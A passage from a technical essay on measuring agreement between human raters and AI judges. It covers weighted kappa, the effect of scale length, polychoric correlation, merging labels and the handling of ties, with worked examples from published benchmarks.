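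Across the 31 data sets and eight changes of power, the estimates were off by 0.002 on average. The largest error was 0.019, for a scale with twelve labels. The main limitation is that authors have to publish the slope and curvature, and a paper that omits quadratic kappa is unlikely to include them. Publishing the number of items at each distance and each rater's label totals would be simpler and would let readers calculate the coefficient exactly for any power.

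### Choosing weights from the cost of errors

*A New Interpretation of the Weighted Kappa Coefficients* (2016) notes that reporting guidelines recommend coefficients of the kappa family for ordered scales but don't explain how to choose the weights. Van Oest suggests a low power if even small disagreements are serious, a high power if only large ones are a problem, and linear weights if there is no clear reason to prefer either.

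A team can make this more precise by asking how many one-step errors are as bad as one two-step error. Linear weights are appropriate if the answer is two, and quadratic weights if it is four. Suppose a judge's three labels mean that a reply is passed, reviewed by a person or blocked, and the team considers confusing "pass" with "block" five times as bad as a one-step error. The penalties are then 1 and 5, and with the counts from the 25-item table, kappa would be 1 − (12 + 5)/(9.2 + 5 × 7.2) = 0.62.

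Cohen allowed researchers to define their own penalties, which don't have to follow a power of the distance between scores. If scores of 4 and 5 both block a reply, researchers can set no penalty for confusing them and a large penalty for confusing 3 with 4.

Penalties can also depend on the direction of the error, which matters when a judge that underrates severity is more dangerous than one that overrates it. In the study of fetal heart recordings, the second expert gave the more serious label in all ten disagreements. Suppose the second expert were an AI judge meant to match the first, and linear weights were adjusted so that underrating was penalized three times as heavily as overrating by the same distance. Kappa would then be 0.79. If the roles were reversed, making the judge the more lenient rater, it would be 0.56. Ordinary linear kappa is 0.66 in both cases. Alpha can't account for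 the direction of the error because it pools the raters' labels.

The team should settle the penalties before it sees any ratings, because the choice can change how the result is described. In *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation*, patients and physical therapists rated exercises on a five-point scale. The same ratings gave a linear kappa of 0.58, described as moderate agreement, and a quadratic kappa of 0.74, described as substantial. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* recommends reporting both versions when disagreements differ in importance. Reporting both makes it harder to report results selectively, but a team that will base a decision on kappa still needs to say in advance which version it will use.

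When two tasks use the same scale and the same errors are equally serious on both, both tasks should use the same penalties for disagreement. Comparing a linear kappa from one task with a quadratic kappa from the other doesn't establish which task has better agreement. Using the same weights is not enough if the scales differ in length, because weighted coefficients also change with the number of scale points.

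## Checking the effect of the number of scale points

Suppose a person and an AI judge rate the severity of the same replies on two scales, and their quadratic kappa is 0.59 on the two-point scale and 0.78 on the ten-point scale. The number of points alone can make their agreement look this much better on the longer scale, even if their impressions of the replies were the same both times.

### The same two raters on scales of different lengths

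A simple model shows how this happens. Two raters each form an impression of how severe a reply is, which can take any value on a continuum. Each rater reports only the scale point whose range contains the impression, so the impression itself is latent, meaning that it isn't recorded. Across all replies, each rater's impressions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between the two raters' impressions is the latent correlation, r, which is 0.8 in this example.

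The scale divides the range from −3 to 3 into k equal steps, and its two end points also include any values outside that range. A two-point scale has one cut at 0, the median. A five-point scale has cuts at −1.8, −0.6, 0.6 and 1.8, so each rater gives the middle score to 45% of replies and each extreme score to about 4%.

| Scale points (k) | Observed agreement | Unweighted kappa | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
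|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Limit for a very fine scale | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

With two points, the raters disagree when their impressions fall on opposite sides of the median. For normal distributions, this happens with probability arccos(r)/π, or 0.205. Observed agreement is therefore 0.795 and chance agreement is 0.5, which gives

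kappa = (2/π) × arcsin(r) = 0.59

As the scale gets finer, even two raters with very similar impressions usually choose different points, so exact matches become rare and unweighted kappa tends to 0.

On a very fine scale, linear kappa compares the average distance between the raters' impressions of the same reply with the average distance between their impressions of two unrelated replies. The first is √(1 − r) times the second, or 0.447 times here, so linear kappa tends to 1 − √(1 − r) = 0.55. Quadratic kappa compares the average squared distances, whose ratio is 1 − r, so it tends to r, or 0.80.

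Linear kappa barely changes between these limits because it averages the ordinary kappas for all the ways of splitting the scale in two. In this model, a split at the median has a kappa of 0.59 and a split one standard deviation away has 0.54. A longer scale adds more splits of the same kind, which hardly changes their average. Quadratic kappa rises because a longer scale has smaller steps, so rounding an impression to a scale point adds a smaller error. These errors lower agreement because they are mostly unrelated between the two raters.

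The pattern is similar for other latent correlations. If r is 0.5, quadratic kappa goes from 0.33 with two points to 0.50 on a very fine scale, while linear kappa goes from 0.33 to 0.29. If r is 0.95, quadratic kappa goes from 0.80 to 0.95 and linear kappa from 0.80 to 0.78. Linear kappa is therefore the safest of the three for comparing agreement across scales of different lengths under this model.

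Kappa also depends on where the cuts are. If both raters flag only the most severe 10% of replies, instead of half, kappa on the two-point scale falls from 0.59 to 0.51. At 1% it is 0.37. Kappa fell much further in the fallible-rater model, which gives every reply the same chance of an error. In the latent model, raters disagree mainly about replies near the cut, and few replies are near a cut that is far from the middle. Severity ratings probably resemble the latent model more closely, since few people would confuse a clearly harmless reply, such as a recipe, with a severe one, such as a bomb threat.

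### Why the gains level off at about seven points

*Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories* (Brenner and Kliebsch, 1996) reports the same contrast between the two weightings. Brenner and Kliebsch expect quadratic kappa to rise with the number of categories "under a broad variety of conditions", while linear kappa appears less sensitive. Warrens also cites Graham and Jackson (1993), who observed that quadratic kappa can be high even when raters seldom match exactly. In the ten-point row above, for example, quadratic kappa is 0.78, but there are exact matches on only 35% of replies.

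Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer (1985), in *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories on Levels of Interrater Reliability*, simulated two raters scoring 200 items on scales with 2 to 100 points. They ran each combination of settings 10,000 times. The settings included how often the raters matched exactly (30%, 50%, 60% or 70% of items) and how often the same rater gave the higher score when they differed. They measured reliability with an intraclass correlation equivalent to quadratic kappa.

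Measured agreement rose most sharply between two and three points, kept rising up to about seven, and then almost stopped. When 60% of ratings matched exactly and neither rater scored consistently higher, it was 0.54 with seven points and 0.59 with 100. Agreement levels off at a similar place in the latent model, where quadratic kappa is 0.75 with seven points and a finer scale can add at most 0.05.

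The two results have different causes, though. Cicchetti and colleagues kept the share of exact matches fixed as they added points, whereas in the latent model it falls from 80% to 35% by the time the scale has ten points. Matching exactly on 60% of items takes far more precision with 100 points than with two, so Cicchetti's simulated raters were in effect better on the longer scales.

Their figures are also close to S, the coefficient that sets chance agreement at 1/k. If A is 0.60, S is 0.53 with seven points and 0.60 with 100. This suggests that most of the rise came from the fall in chance agreement, which would happen if the simulated disagreements were scattered across the whole scale. Real raters who disagree on a severity score tend to choose neighbouring points, so the study is weak evidence about how much a longer scale would help them.

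Cicchetti and colleagues recommend about seven scale points to researchers who have no better basis for choosing. They limit this advice to scales that measure an underlying continuous quantity, so it applies to severity but not to a list of harm types.

### When the scale changes the raters' behaviour

So far, the raters' impressions have stayed fixed, but a different scale may also change how people and models judge. A person might use only multiples of ten on a 0–100 scale, or think harder about each reply because the scale allows finer distinctions. Raters can score the same items on both scales to separate these changes in behaviour from the arithmetic effect of the number of points. The analyst rounds the fine-scale scores to the coarse scale and recalculates the coefficient, so any change is arithmetic. Any remaining difference from the coefficient for the scores raters actually gave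 on the coarse scale must come from their behaviour or from random variation.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had people and AI judges score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six existing benchmarks, 25 from each. Twelve graduate students scored every item on every scale. They waited about a week or more before scoring the same benchmark on a different scale, and they saw the items in random order. The six AI judges included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Mistral 7B.

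For each item, Li and colleagues averaged the people's scores and the models' scores separately, then calculated the intraclass correlation between the two sets of averages. They used a version that is also lower when one group scores consistently higher than the other.

| Benchmark | What raters scored | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
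| ToxiGen | Toxicity of a text | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice | Response to a moral dilemma | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval | Quality of a summary | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of an answer | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of a chatbot's answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The 0–5 scale had the highest agreement overall and on four of the six benchmarks. Li and colleagues describe 0–10 as consistently the weakest choice, although it was the best on MT-Bench. The average gap between people's and models' scores was also smallest on 0–5, at 11.1% of the scale's length, compared with 12.2% on 0–10 and 11.5% on 0–100.

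Having more scale points should increase agreement, so the number of points can't explain the advantage of 0–5. If raters could give only whole numbers, the 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales would have 6, 11 and 101 points. With a latent correlation of 0.8, quadratic kappa would be 0.74, 0.78 and 0.80, respectively. That is a rise of about 0.04 from 0–5 to 0–10, whereas the experiment found a fall of 0.05.

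Even that predicted rise is too large for this experiment. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so a person torn between 3 and 4 could answer 3.5. Averaging over twelve people or six models removes most of the remaining rounding error. An intraclass correlation also doesn't change if everyone doubles their scores. The arithmetic effect should therefore have been close to zero, which leaves the raters' behaviour and random variation as the possible explanations.

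Li and colleagues favour a behavioural explanation, suggesting that the range of numbers changes how raters translate an impression into a score. They offer some support for this by rescaling every score to run from 0 to 1 and checking whether each model gave the same item the same score on all three scales. Averaged over the six models, the intraclass correlation was 0.96 on MoralChoice but only 0.74 on MT-Bench, where Mistral's was 0.48. If a model only stretched one internal score to fit each scale, its correlation would be close to 1. However, some of this inconsistency may be noise, because the models ran at a temperature of 1, at which the same prompt can produce different answers.

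The low result for 0–10 seems to come largely from a few people. On that scale, the men's agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751, while the women's fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. The men also agreed less with each other, at 0.836 compared with about 0.90 on the other two scales. The women's agreement with each other hardly changed between 0–5 and 0–10, and the models' agreement with each other was slightly higher on 0–10. With only six men, one or two unusual sets of scores could have caused this drop.

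Li and colleagues repeated the analysis for Llama and Gemini at four temperatures, and agreement was higher on the 0–5 scale than on the 0–10 scale in all eight comparisons. This makes randomness in the models' answers an unlikely explanation. But all eight comparisons use the same human scores, so they can't rule out a problem with the human scores on the 0–10 scale.

The paper's tables have no confidence intervals. If the intraclass correlation behaves roughly like an ordinary correlation, the 95% interval around the overall 0.853 runs from about 0.80 to 0.89. For the 0.565 on TruthfulQA, which is based on 25 items, it runs from about 0.22 to 0.79. The comparison between scales is more precise than these intervals imply because all the scales were tested on the same items, but the ranking on any single benchmark could easily change with new items. The experiment is a good reason to keep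 the scale constant across tasks, but it doesn't establish that 0–5 is the best scale for AI judges in general.

Stronger judges may also be less affected by the scale. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight AI judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of replies built to mislead judges. They report that stronger judges were less sensitive to granularity, or how finely the judge has to rate, but give no figures for the difference. They also tested a related weakness, sensitivity to the order of the two replies. Swapping the order changed 32% of the weakest judge's verdicts and 12–15% of those from the MiniMax models, which were among the more accurate judges. If granularity follows a similar pattern, better models would reduce the effect of the scale but not eliminate it.

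### Estimating the latent correlation

If the number of points changes the coefficient, an analyst can try to estimate the latent correlation instead and compare that between tasks. The estimate is called the polychoric correlation, or the tetrachoric correlation when both raters have two labels. *Robust Estimation of Polychoric Correlation* (Welz, Mair and Alfons, 2024) describes the usual model. It has the same normal distributions as above, but each rater has their own cut points, which don't have to be evenly spaced.

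The quicker of two common methods first converts each rater's base rates into cut points. If a judge calls 20% of replies unsafe, its cut point is 0.84, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 20% of the time. The analyst then finds the correlation that makes the observed agreement table most likely. The slower method estimates the cut points and the correlation together.

In this hypothetical table, a person calls half of 100 replies unsafe and a judge calls only 20 unsafe:

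| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: unsafe** | 19 | 31 | 50 |
| **Person: safe** | 1 | 49 | 50 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Kappa is only 0.36, but the estimated latent correlation is 0.80, the same as for the raters at the start of this section. The judge and the person order the replies by severity in much the same way, but the judge has a higher threshold for calling a reply unsafe (0.84, compared with 0 for the person). If the team could lower the judge's threshold until it flagged half the replies, as the person does, kappa would be 0.59 under the model.

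The latent correlation leaves out that difference in strictness, so it can't replace kappa for someone deciding whether to use the judge as it is. This judge passes 31 of the 50 replies that the person finds unsafe. A report should therefore give the cut points next to the correlation. The estimate can also be sensitive to small changes in the counts. If the person had confirmed 18 of the judge's 20 flags instead of 19, with the totals unchanged, the estimate would have been about 0.71.

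When both raters put about half the items under each of two labels, the analyst can skip the search and use

r = sin(π × kappa/2)

In the table of 100 replies from the first section, the person and the judge each flagged about half, and their kappa was 0.70, which implies a latent correlation of about 0.89. On the five-point scale used above, raters with that correlation would have a quadratic kappa of about 0.80. A team that finds 0.70 for safe/unsafe and 0.80 for a five-point severity score therefore has no evidence that its raters agree better about severity.

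With five points, the correction is usually small. In one five-by-five table from *Correlation Coefficients*, a page on rasch.org, the ordinary correlation is 0.61 and the polychoric correlation is 0.67.

### When the latent correlation misleads

The estimate depends on the assumption that the two raters' impressions are jointly normal, which is awkward for severity ratings. Most replies to ordinary users are simply harmless, but under the model they differ in severity and all fall below the first cut. If the raters agree on which replies are harmful but not on how harmful those replies are, the estimate can overstate their agreement on the degree of harm.

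Researchers long thought that moderate departures from normality did little damage. According to Welz and colleagues, that belief came from flawed simulations. Once the supposedly non-normal impressions in those simulations were cut into scale points, the data were indistinguishable from data produced by normal impressions. Later simulations without the flaw showed large biases. Jin and Yang-Wallentin found that the estimate can be substantially biased even when the skewness and tail weight are not large.

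Adding scale points doesn't solve the problem quickly. *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Ordinal Data* (Moss and Grønneberg, 2023) works out which latent correlations fit a given table if the analyst knows each variable's distribution but not how the two vary together. Even with ten categories per variable, the range of possible correlations is too wide to be useful. In one example, where one variable has four categories and the other is observed exactly, the true correlation is 0.35, but the data fit any value from about −0.01 to 0.61. If the analyst doesn't know the variables' separate distributions, any correlation between −1 and 1 fits.

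Some polychoric correlations may still be useful, because Moss and Grønneberg allow for every possible joint distribution, including some that would be strange for two people reading the same replies. But their result means that much of the estimate's precision comes from the normal assumption rather than the ratings. Welz and colleagues point to a statistical test of that assumption, which analysts should run when the scale has enough points. The test can't detect a problem in a two-by-two table, because some pair of cuts and some correlation will reproduce the table exactly.

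Careless ratings are another risk. Welz and colleagues show that a small fraction of uninformative answers can bias the usual estimate considerably. They developed an alternative that gives less weight to answers that fit the model poorly. On data from a personality questionnaire, the two estimates differed by up to 0.3, probably because some people had answered without reading the questions. Tired annotators could cause the same bias, as could a judge that returns a default score when it fails to process a reply.

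Differences in cut points lower the estimated correlation when many people share the work and the analyst puts all their scores in a single column. They don't cause this problem with two fixed raters, because the model estimates each rater's cut points separately. Suppose the latent correlation between the judge and any one person is 0.8, but the people's cut points are shifted up or down relative to each other by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimate from the combined column would be 0.8/√1.25, or 0.72. A comparison between a task with a single expert and one with a large pool of annotators could show this gap even if everyone perceived severity equally well. The estimate also falls if one rater's standards drift during a long session.

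The model also assumes that severity is a single dimension. If a person rates replies by the physical danger they could cause and a judge rates them by how offensive they are, the latent correlation mostly measures how often danger and offensiveness occur together in the sample. Adding polite instructions for making poison to the sample would lower the correlation, and adding violent threats full of slurs would raise it, even if neither rater changed. Having both raters score danger and offensiveness separately would show where they actually disagree.

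Finally, the latent correlation depends on how varied the items are, just as quadratic kappa does. It would be 0.8 if true severity accounted for 80% of the variance in each rater's impressions and unrelated errors for the other 20%. In a sample with half as much variance in true severity, the same raters with the same errors would have a latent correlation of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 0.67. Estimating the latent correlation can remove the effect of different scale lengths, but we can't infer much about the raters from a difference between two tasks unless their items are similarly varied.

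## Merging labels and leaving out ties

After the raters have finished, analysts sometimes combine two harm categories that raters keep confusing, or leave out ties when the task was to pick the better of two replies. These changes can shift the agreement figure by more than the difference in agreement between two tasks.

### Which mergers raise kappa

Merging two labels turns every disagreement between them into a match. It also raises chance agreement, because guessing raters match more often when there are fewer labels. Kappa rises or falls depending on which effect is larger. Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, gives a test that goes back to Schouten. For labels i and j, calculate

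(aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ)/(pᵢqⱼ + pⱼqᵢ)

where aᵢⱼ is again the share of items that the first rater labels i and the second labels j, and pᵢ and qⱼ are the raters' base rates. This ratio compares the observed disagreement between the two labels with the disagreement expected by chance. For all the labels together, the same ratio is (1 − A)/(1 − E), which equals 1 − kappa. Merging i and j raises kappa if their ratio is above 1 − kappa and lowers it if their ratio is below.

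1 − kappa is a weighted average of the ratios for all the pairs, so unless the ratios are all equal, at least one is above the average and at least one is below it. With three or more labels, therefore, at least one merger almost always raises kappa and another lowers it.

The two neurologists who sorted 149 patients into four diagnoses had a kappa of 0.208 and an S of 0.239, so the threshold for their table is 0.792. These are the six ways to merge two of their labels:

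| Labels merged | Disagreements between them | Expected by chance | Ratio | Kappa after merging | S after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and probable | 38 | 37.4 | 1.02 | 0.328 | 0.527 |
| Probable and possible | 17 | 12.2 | 1.40 | 0.285 | 0.315 |
| Possible and doubtful | 9 | 5.7 | 1.58 | 0.252 | 0.235 |
| Probable and doubtful | 7 | 11.1 | 0.63 | 0.190 | 0.215 |
| Certain and possible | 10 | 23.0 | 0.44 | 0.111 | 0.245 |
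| Certain and doubtful | 4 | 18.0 | 0.22 | 0.093 | 0.185 |

Kappa and S move in opposite directions in two of these rows. The test for S is simpler. In the paper that reprints this table, Warrens derives a condition for merging two labels to raise S, which is equivalent to the two labels accounting for more than 1/(k − 1)² of all disagreements. With four labels, the threshold is one ninth of 85, or 9.4 patients. Disagreements between certain and possible involve 10 patients, just above the threshold, and those between possible and doubtful involve 9, just below it.

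At least one merger raises S unless the raters already agree on everything. With k labels there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the average pair accounts for 2/(k(k − 1)) of the disagreements, which is above the threshold whenever k is at least 3. Sometimes no merger lowers S. Warrens gives a three-label table with an S of 0.55 in which every merger raises it to 0.60. These results are consistent with the earlier finding that unused labels raise S, because an unused label adds no disagreements, whereas merging two labels that raters confuse removes some.

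Merging labels doesn't always change kappa. Warrens (2014), in *On Agreement Tables with Constant Kappa Values*, shows tables in which every pair of labels has the same ratio. In one of them, kappa is 0.60 whichever labels the analyst merges, and linear and quadratic kappa are also 0.60. The 2010 theorem doesn't exclude these tables, so its wording is slightly too broad. Merging also leaves kappa unchanged in the fallible-rater model with evenly spread errors. Raters who are 85% accurate on four equally common labels have a kappa of 0.64. Merging the labels into two pairs raises their accuracy to 90%, but kappa is still 0.64. A clear change in kappa after a merger therefore suggests that the raters confuse some labels more than others.

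### One label against the rest

An analyst can also merge every label except one, which shows how well the raters agree on that label alone.

| Label kept separate | Observed agreement | Kappa | S | Weight (1 − E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.651 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.526 |
| Probable | 0.584 | −0.02 | 0.17 | 0.407 |
| Possible | 0.758 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.274 |
| Doubtful or no | 0.866 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.233 |

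The neurologists agreed about "probable" slightly less often than expected by chance. The overall kappa of 0.21 is the average of the four kappas in the table, weighted by the last column. *Cohen's Kappa is a Weighted Average* (Warrens, 2011) proves that the overall kappa can be calculated this way for any type of merger, as long as the average includes every merger of that type.

Merging labels step by step can move kappa even further. Warrens's 2010 paper uses a table comparing the occupational status of 3,500 British fathers and sons, which has a kappa of 0.18 with five classes. Merging these down to two classes gives a kappa of 0.41 with one sequence of mergers and −0.28 with another.

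### Agreement with and without ties

Leaving out ties removes items as well as the "tie" label. The best-known example is MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for comparing chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had 58 people, mostly graduate students, choose the better of two chatbots' answers or call a tie. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped. The researchers counted conflicting verdicts as a tie, so some of GPT-4's ties reflect the order of the answers rather than their quality.

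The table gives their results for the first part of each question. The kappas are calculated on the assumption that all labels are equally common, so E is 1/3 with ties and 1/2 without them.

| Raters | Agreement with ties | Kappa | Agreement without ties | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% of 1,343 votes | 0.49 | 85% of 859 votes | 0.70 |
| Two people | 63% of 721 votes | 0.45 | 81% of 479 votes | 0.62 |

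Kappa between GPT-4 and people rises by 0.21 when votes with a tie are left out, although no verdict changes. If every vote counts equally, the published percentages imply that GPT-4 and the person chose the same winner in about 730 of the 1,343 votes and opposite winners in about 129. Both called a tie in about 156, and only one did in the other 328. More than 70% of their disagreements were therefore about whether there was a winner.

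This breakdown can also be used to check the assumption that the labels are equally common. About 24% of verdicts were ties. If the rest were split evenly between the two positions, pooled chance agreement would be 0.35, close to the assumed 1/3. If GPT-4 and the people called ties equally often, kappa for tie versus no tie would be only about 0.33. GPT-4 agreed with people much better on which answer won than on whether there was a tie.

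Ties tend to occur on the hardest comparisons, so leaving them out makes the remaining set easier. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that people called more ties when two models were closely matched, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the estimated margin of preference. It describes results without ties as best-case estimates. Even with ties left out, Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between the two chatbots' win rates grew.

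Some researchers select items even more strictly. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured accuracy on the 1,132 of 1,814 MT-Bench items where the human judges unanimously preferred one answer. This is reasonable for testing whether an LLM judge gets clear cases right, but the result shouldn't be compared directly with one from a task that kept its disputed items.

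If analysts also drop the items that the judge called a tie, the judge's own answers determine which items count. Zheng and colleagues' results for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, show why this matters:

| AI judge compared with people | Agreement with ties | Share of votes without a tie | Agreement on those votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 63% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 51% | 83% |
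| Claude | 53% | 48% | 84% |

The three judges are within four points of each other when ties are left out, but GPT-4 is ten points ahead when ties are included, partly because it gave a definite verdict more often. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a comparison of eight AI judges on advertising in chatbot replies, warns that large differences in the use of ties affect both raw and chance-corrected agreement.

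### Other ways to count a tie

Dropping ties doesn't show how often raters would have agreed if they had been unable to call ties. If GPT-4 and the human raters had flipped a coin wherever they actually called a tie, they would have agreed on about 72% of the 1,343 votes, for a kappa of 0.45. Real raters forced to choose might agree more often than that, but 85% is far too high an estimate.

A more generous rule counts a tie as agreement with any verdict. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) used this rule for two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and their agreement on one set of comparisons rose from 30.5% to 86.5%. The higher figure should be compared with a higher chance baseline. Across the whole study, GPT-4o called ties in 32% of comparisons and Llama in 17%. Two judges who guessed at random with those tie rates, and split their other verdicts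 evenly, would agree 34% of the time under the strict rule and 72% under the generous one.

Linear weights are a better compromise because they treat a disagreement between a tie and a win as half as serious as one between opposite wins. With the reconstructed MT-Bench votes and pooled base rates, linear kappa is 0.54, compared with 0.48 for unweighted kappa. Linear weighting keeps all the items and applies the same half penalty when calculating chance agreement.

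### A gap of 34 to 41 points

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) also used MT-Bench, in a much larger test that ran 21 AI judges from nine providers on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. MT-Bench provided 2,391 comparisons with human labels of A, B or tie. JudgeBench provided 350 items with an objectively correct choice, and RewardBench provided 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. The judges ran at temperature 0, with their built-in reasoning suppressed where possible. They produced about 541,000 judgments, including repeated runs and swapped orders to test consistency and position bias, but the agreement test used one verdict per item.

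Here are five of the 21 judges, with raw agreement followed by kappa:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 / 0.511 | 0.964 / 0.841 | 0.956 / 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 / 0.489 | 0.956 / 0.875 | 0.943 / 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 / 0.465 | 0.664 / 0.283 | 0.892 / 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 / 0.457 | 0.812 / 0.606 | 0.940 / 0.879 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.788 / 0.376 | 0.696 / 0.372 | 0.901 / 0.798 |

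On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance. They give chance agreement as about 1/3 and write that raw agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 then corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. The arithmetic doesn't work. With E at 1/3, Gemini's raw agreement of 0.849 gives

kappa = (0.849 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.77

and the published value is 0.511. To find what chance agreement the two published figures require, solve the kappa formula for E:

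E = (A − kappa)/(1 − kappa)

For Gemini, this is 0.338/0.489, or 0.69. For the 21 judges, it ranges from 0.66 to 0.72.

Chance agreement (E) can't plausibly be as high as 0.69 on MT-Bench. In Cohen's kappa, E is an average of one rater's label shares, weighted by the other's, so it can't exceed the share of either rater's most common label. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used 400 MT-Bench items with reference labels of 158 A, 145 B and 97 ties. The most common label, A, makes up 39.5% of these, or 52% without the ties, so no judge could have an E that high on those items.

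The likely explanation is that the two figures come from different sets of items. Norman and colleagues state that their raw agreement leaves out items that people labeled as ties, but they don't say this about kappa. If kappa includes those items, Gemini's raw agreement on the full set would be about

0.511 × 0.667 + 0.333 = 0.67

Both values are then close to the 66% with ties and 85% without ties that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4. *Judging the Judges* kept the ties, and its best kappa was 0.549, also close to Gemini's 0.511.

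On this reading, about 17 of the 34 points in Gemini's gap come from leaving ties out of one figure, and about 16 come from the chance correction. For the other judges, the same calculation gives a chance correction of 16 to 21 points, so roughly half of the reported gap doesn't come from the chance correction. If Norman and colleagues had left ties out of both figures, Gemini's kappa would have been about 0.70, and the gap would have been 15 points.

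Norman and colleagues' values for Krippendorff's alpha fit this explanation. They write that alpha and kappa are equal for two raters with unordered labels, but on MT-Bench alpha is 0.005 to 0.020 lower for every judge. On RewardBench, which has no ties among its reference labels, the two match to three decimal places. Since alpha pools the raters' base rates and kappa doesn't, the MT-Bench difference suggests that judges and people used some labels at different rates, as they would if the judges called fewer ties than people did. This is an inference, and checking it would require recalculating both figures from the individual verdicts, which Norman and colleagues plan to release.

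They also write, incorrectly, that "balanced label distributions raise expected-by-chance agreement". Uneven use of the labels raises it. With three balanced labels, MT-Bench should have had a smaller correction for chance than a two-label task with the same raw agreement.

Their advice to report a chance-corrected figure next to raw agreement is still sound, and so is their warning against relying on one benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, and both ranks are based on kappa. But if the MT-Bench kappas include ties, they partly measure whether a judge calls ties when people do, which JudgeBench doesn't test.

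### Why the gap differs between benchmarks

Even when A and kappa come from the same items, the gap between them isn't a property of the judge or of the chance correction alone. Substituting the formula for kappa gives

A − kappa = E(1 − A)/(1 − E)

The gap grows as chance agreement (E) rises and shrinks as observed agreement (A) rises. With two equally common labels, E/(1 − E) is 1, so the gap is 1 − A. A judge with 96% agreement has a gap of 4 points and a judge with 65% agreement has a gap of 35, even though the formula uses the same chance agreement for both. With three equally common labels, the gap is half as large for the same observed agreement.

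The formula accounts for most of the difference between RewardBench and JudgeBench. The table averages over all 21 judges and assumes two equally common labels, so it leaves out ties in MT-Bench.

| Benchmark | Mean raw agreement | Expected gap | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.912 | 8.8 points | 10.2 points |
| JudgeBench | 0.791 | 20.9 points | 23.7 points |
| MT-Bench | 0.831 | 16.9 points | 38.6 points |

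JudgeBench has a larger gap than RewardBench mainly because the judges agreed with its labels less often. Only MT-Bench is far from the expected value.

The check for E can also reveal other mismatches. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) report an accuracy of 0.827 and an alpha of 0.478 for people on MT-Bench, and they attribute the difference to chance agreement. Those figures would require an E of 0.67. For Llama 3.1 compared with people, the published accuracy of 0.556 and alpha of 0.239 would require an E of only 0.42. But accuracy in that paper measures agreement with the majority of the human votes, while alpha compares individual raters and uses ordinal distances. Because the two figures measure different things, the difference between them doesn't isolate chance agreement.

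Before using the check, an analyst should confirm that the coefficient is unweighted and that both figures cover the same raters and items. The implied E should be about 1/k if the k labels are equally common, and higher if both raters favor the same label. For Cohen's kappa, it can't exceed either rater's largest base rate. If the implied E isn't plausible for the label set, the analyst should look for dropped ties, missing answers or averages over different pairs of raters.

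Rounding matters when agreement is high. Published values of 0.96 for A and 0.92 for kappa imply an E of 0.50, but the unrounded values could imply an E anywhere from about 0.40 to 0.59. A small mismatch near full agreement is therefore weak evidence of an error. The MT-Bench figures have three decimals and all 21 judges show the same discrepancy, so rounding can't explain it.

### Rules for merging

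The team should decide on any merger before it sees the labels. There are 13 ways to merge four labels without putting everything under one, and more than four million ways to merge twelve hazards. For the neurologists' table, the 13 mergers give kappas from −0.02 to 0.42. Someone who searches through the possible mergers for a good result will probably find one, but may not get the same result on new items.

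The choice of which labels to merge should depend on the decision they will support. If doctors treat everyone whose diagnosis is certain or probable, those two labels belong together, and the neurologists' kappa for treating or not treating is 0.41. If doctors treat only patients whose diagnosis is certain, kappa is 0.34. Likewise, "dual-use" belongs with "unsafe" if both kinds of request go to a human reviewer, and with "safe" if the model answers both. If all three labels lead to different actions, the team shouldn't merge any of them, even if merging would raise kappa.

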